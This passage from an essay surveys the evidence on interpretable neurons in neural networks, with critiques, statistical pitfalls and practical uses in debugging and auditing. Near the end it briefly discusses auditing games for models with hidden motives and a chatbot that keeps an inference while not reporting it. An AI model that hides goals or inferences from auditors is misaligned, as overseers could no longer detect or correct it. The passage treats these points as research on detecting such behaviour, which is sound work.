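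According to Cammarata, InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret because flaws in the network's design overloaded its later layers. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition predicts.

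Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In this kind of model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Each sign is called a "neuron pole", and a neuron's two poles may serve different purposes. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

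Cammarata warns against relying on these numbers, because they depend on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as a single function. A neuron that detects the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched this neuron develop might call it polysemantic rather than see a single function that had broadened.

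The essay contrasts its estimate of 90% with two figures from 2023. The median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rating scheme, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure progress.

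A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with guesses based on the descriptions. Where the activations were strong, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Most feature labels have not been tested this way, by making predictions on new text, but random text is an easier contrast than passages that nearly fit the description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

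Some apparent mixtures of concepts also disappear when researchers look at what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron contributes "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

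### What labelled neurons leave out

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model operates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata agrees that the work is not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

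Potts's objection is weaker against the companion paper, which appeared three weeks later, than against the essay. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, though they seem to. Cammarata's figure is the percentage of neurons for which somebody can identify a function. A much stricter measure of understanding is how well a model would work if it contained only the parts that researchers can account for.

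Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, applied a standard of that kind to sparse autoencoders. When researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The drop had seemed modest because papers reported it as a small rise in the loss. But large models need a lot of extra computing power to reduce the loss slightly, so a rise of 0.5 matters much more when the loss is 1.5 than when it is 4.5.

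The same conversion makes a small rise in loss reported by Goodfire look more important. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If doubling the computing power used in training lowers the loss by 3%, the trimmed model would be about as good as one trained with half the computing power. Each weak activation is small, but together they would be doing something that took a lot of training to learn.

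*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary models, though by as little as 1.4 times in one of them. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

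Even a perfect label for each of 286,000 neurons would not explain a reply, because the reply depends on how the neurons combine. Small errors in the labels also compound. If a prediction depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and each description has an independent 95% chance of being right in that context, all 20 are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the network might produce the same output despite several wrong links. Testing labels one at a time would not show whether it does.

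testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a better test: an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and should do so better than simply reading the prompt. The suggested situations include gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and attempts to get round its safety training. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test in this spirit on three other tools, none of which helped. The neuron descriptions may do better, but so far they have predicted neurons rather than replies.

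Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still exist elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. If a network stores two features in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, so a researcher can separate them exactly. More importantly here, legible neurons don't show that the residual stream is free of overlap. Beckmann and colleagues, for example, traced some of the taxi network's wrong turns to overlapping patterns there. Cammarata's case against superposition in image models is fairly persuasive and a good reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't justify assuming that features don't overlap elsewhere in a network.

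### When two explanations fit

A network may also lack a single correct explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and the answers to some questions about networks are not identifiable.

Suppose a car's network stores two numbers about a pedestrian, p for how fast they are approaching the kerb and q for how often they have glanced at the traffic, and a later layer outputs p + q. One researcher reports that the network represents approach speed and glance frequency and adds them. Another reports that it represents readiness to cross, p + q, and a second quantity, p − q, which the later layer does not use. If p = 3 and q = 1, the first researcher has the numbers 3 and 1, the second has 4 and 2, and both correctly predict an output of 4.

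Interventions don't help, because each researcher can translate any change into the other's terms. For example, raising q by 1 is the same as raising readiness by 1 and lowering the ignored quantity by 1. So no experiment on the network's output could reveal whether it represents readiness to cross.

Neurons partly solve this problem. The network applies its threshold-like function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own coordinates special. If this network applied a threshold to p and to q before adding them, the first description would stay simple and the second would become awkward. This is one of the better arguments for studying neurons. However, the residual stream has no such built-in coordinates, and most of the probes in earlier sections read from it.

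In other cases, the ambiguity remains only because too few tests have been run. Prakash and colleagues couldn't tell exactly what their model retrieves about the character being watched because their stories had only two characters. Stories with more characters could settle the question. When two explanations agree on every possible prediction, an engineer can use either. The choice matters mostly when someone wants to apply a loaded word such as "intention" to one of them.

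Explanations can also fit by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive once in 1,000 times, it will mark about 50 of 50,000 inactive locations as active.

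According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against explicit alternatives. An easy first step is to run the same method on a random network and see whether the resulting explanation looks any less plausible. Many of the better intervention studies already include a similar check, comparing their chosen direction with random ones.

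### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording (2017) studied this question using a system that people already understand completely. They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

One method was to disable each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs might help add two numbers in a way the other games happen not to use, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the picture, though that isn't their function. The methods found plenty of structure but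 didn't reveal how the chip works: a few registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit combines them, and a stored program determines what happens next.

This result casts doubt on the practice of naming a component after the task that breaks when it is ablated. But researchers who study neural networks have tools that Jonas and Kording didn't use on the chip. In the lookback experiments, for example, researchers copied internal values from one run into another. If Jonas and Kording had copied a register's contents from one run of a game into another, and the player's score had changed to match, they would have learned what the register held, which breaking it could not show.

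Unlike a trained network, whose learned abilities are in its weights, a 6502 chip depends on the program in memory for much of what it does. Studying its transistors during a game is therefore an indirect way to learn about the game. But engineers designed the chip in separable parts and wrote a manual for it. Nobody can check an account of a chatbot against a manual, so it makes sense to try each method first on networks built so that the correct account is already known.

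### Thousands of weak cues

Some predictions may have no short explanation, however good the tools become. A chatbot might guess that a user is a child from a thousand hints in vocabulary, spelling and topic, each of which means little alone. Suppose each hint points to "child" 52% of the time when the user is a child and 48% of the time when the user is an adult, the hints are independent, and the network goes with the majority.

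| Number of hints used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

The ten hints that contribute most to one of the network's guesses would together do barely better than a coin toss. Removing any one hint has almost no effect, so ablating them one by one would suggest that the network uses none of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar but broader argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, comparing AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behaviour arises from a vast number of interacting parts. They doubt that anyone can compress a huge model into an account that is both accurate and short enough to grasp, and they think years of bottom-up work have produced little for the effort. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that represent something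 recognisable, and test whether researchers can read and control them.

In the example, though, only the list of hints is long. The rule for using them is just "go with the majority", and the network has to store the running total somewhere. Researchers could read the total with a probe, then change it and see whether the reply changes. That is roughly what Chen and colleagues did with the user's age and income. Although they never listed the cues, the user model they studied had predictable effects on the replies.

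The cues may also fall into groups that can be named. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If the cues can be grouped, "spelling mistakes and school topics" can be a correct explanation without a list of all thousand items. This shorter explanation will lose some accuracy, and for some predictions it may lose most of it. A rule with four adjustable numbers was enough to describe the monkeys' choices, but a person's reaction to a joke may not reduce to such a simple rule.

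This answer supports much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case, since reading a total without its parts is top-down work. But the parts still matter when the total is wrong. If a chatbot mistakes a dyslexic adult for a child, researchers can see the mistake in the total, but they need to examine the hints that make it up to learn that spelling was the cause.

### How much is enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for a complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. Under this approach, how accurate an explanation has to be depends on what it is used for and what happens if it is wrong.

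Debugging requires the least complete understanding, because an engineer can act on a lead that is right one time in five if each lead takes an hour to check. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, NLA descriptions led researchers to the training data, where they found the faulty examples. The descriptions could have been wrong in most of their details, as such descriptions often are, and still have been useful.

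Auditors, who can confirm suspicions by other means, can also tolerate many false leads. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a fine-tuned model. Using neurons doesn't require labelled examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is.

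An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with NLAs found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has such a motive. If an audit that would detect it 13% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 18%. Ten independent audits would find the motive 75% of the time, but repeated audits with the same tool aren't independent, since whatever made the first miss the motive will probably make the others miss it too.

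Understanding has to be most complete when it is used to show that a system doesn't do something. A bank might want to show that its chatbot doesn't infer customers' ethnicity, or a regulator might require it to. A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence, because it may have been trained to detect the wrong thing, as the first Othello probes were. Cammarata's figures wouldn't settle the question either. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and if 2% to 4% of them are not understood, an inference about ethnicity could involve any of those 40,000 to 80,000.

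It is easier to show that an inference has little effect on what the system does. The bank could take real conversations, change only the cues to ethnicity, and check whether the advice changes. If it finds no change in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, it can be 95% confident that the cues change the advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations. This evidence is behavioural, and it doesn't cover customers who write in ways that the sample missed. If researchers knew which internal steps turn a customer's messages into advice, they could extend the evidence by looking for inputs that would bring ethnicity into those steps and testing them.

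Deleting the inference is difficult. Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge in a model rather than remove it. A chatbot trained not to mention ethnicity might likewise keep inferring it without reporting it, which would make the problem harder to find. Withholding the information is more reliable where possible. A system that receives a transcript instead of a recording can't infer anything from the customer's accent, though it can still infer a good deal from their surname.
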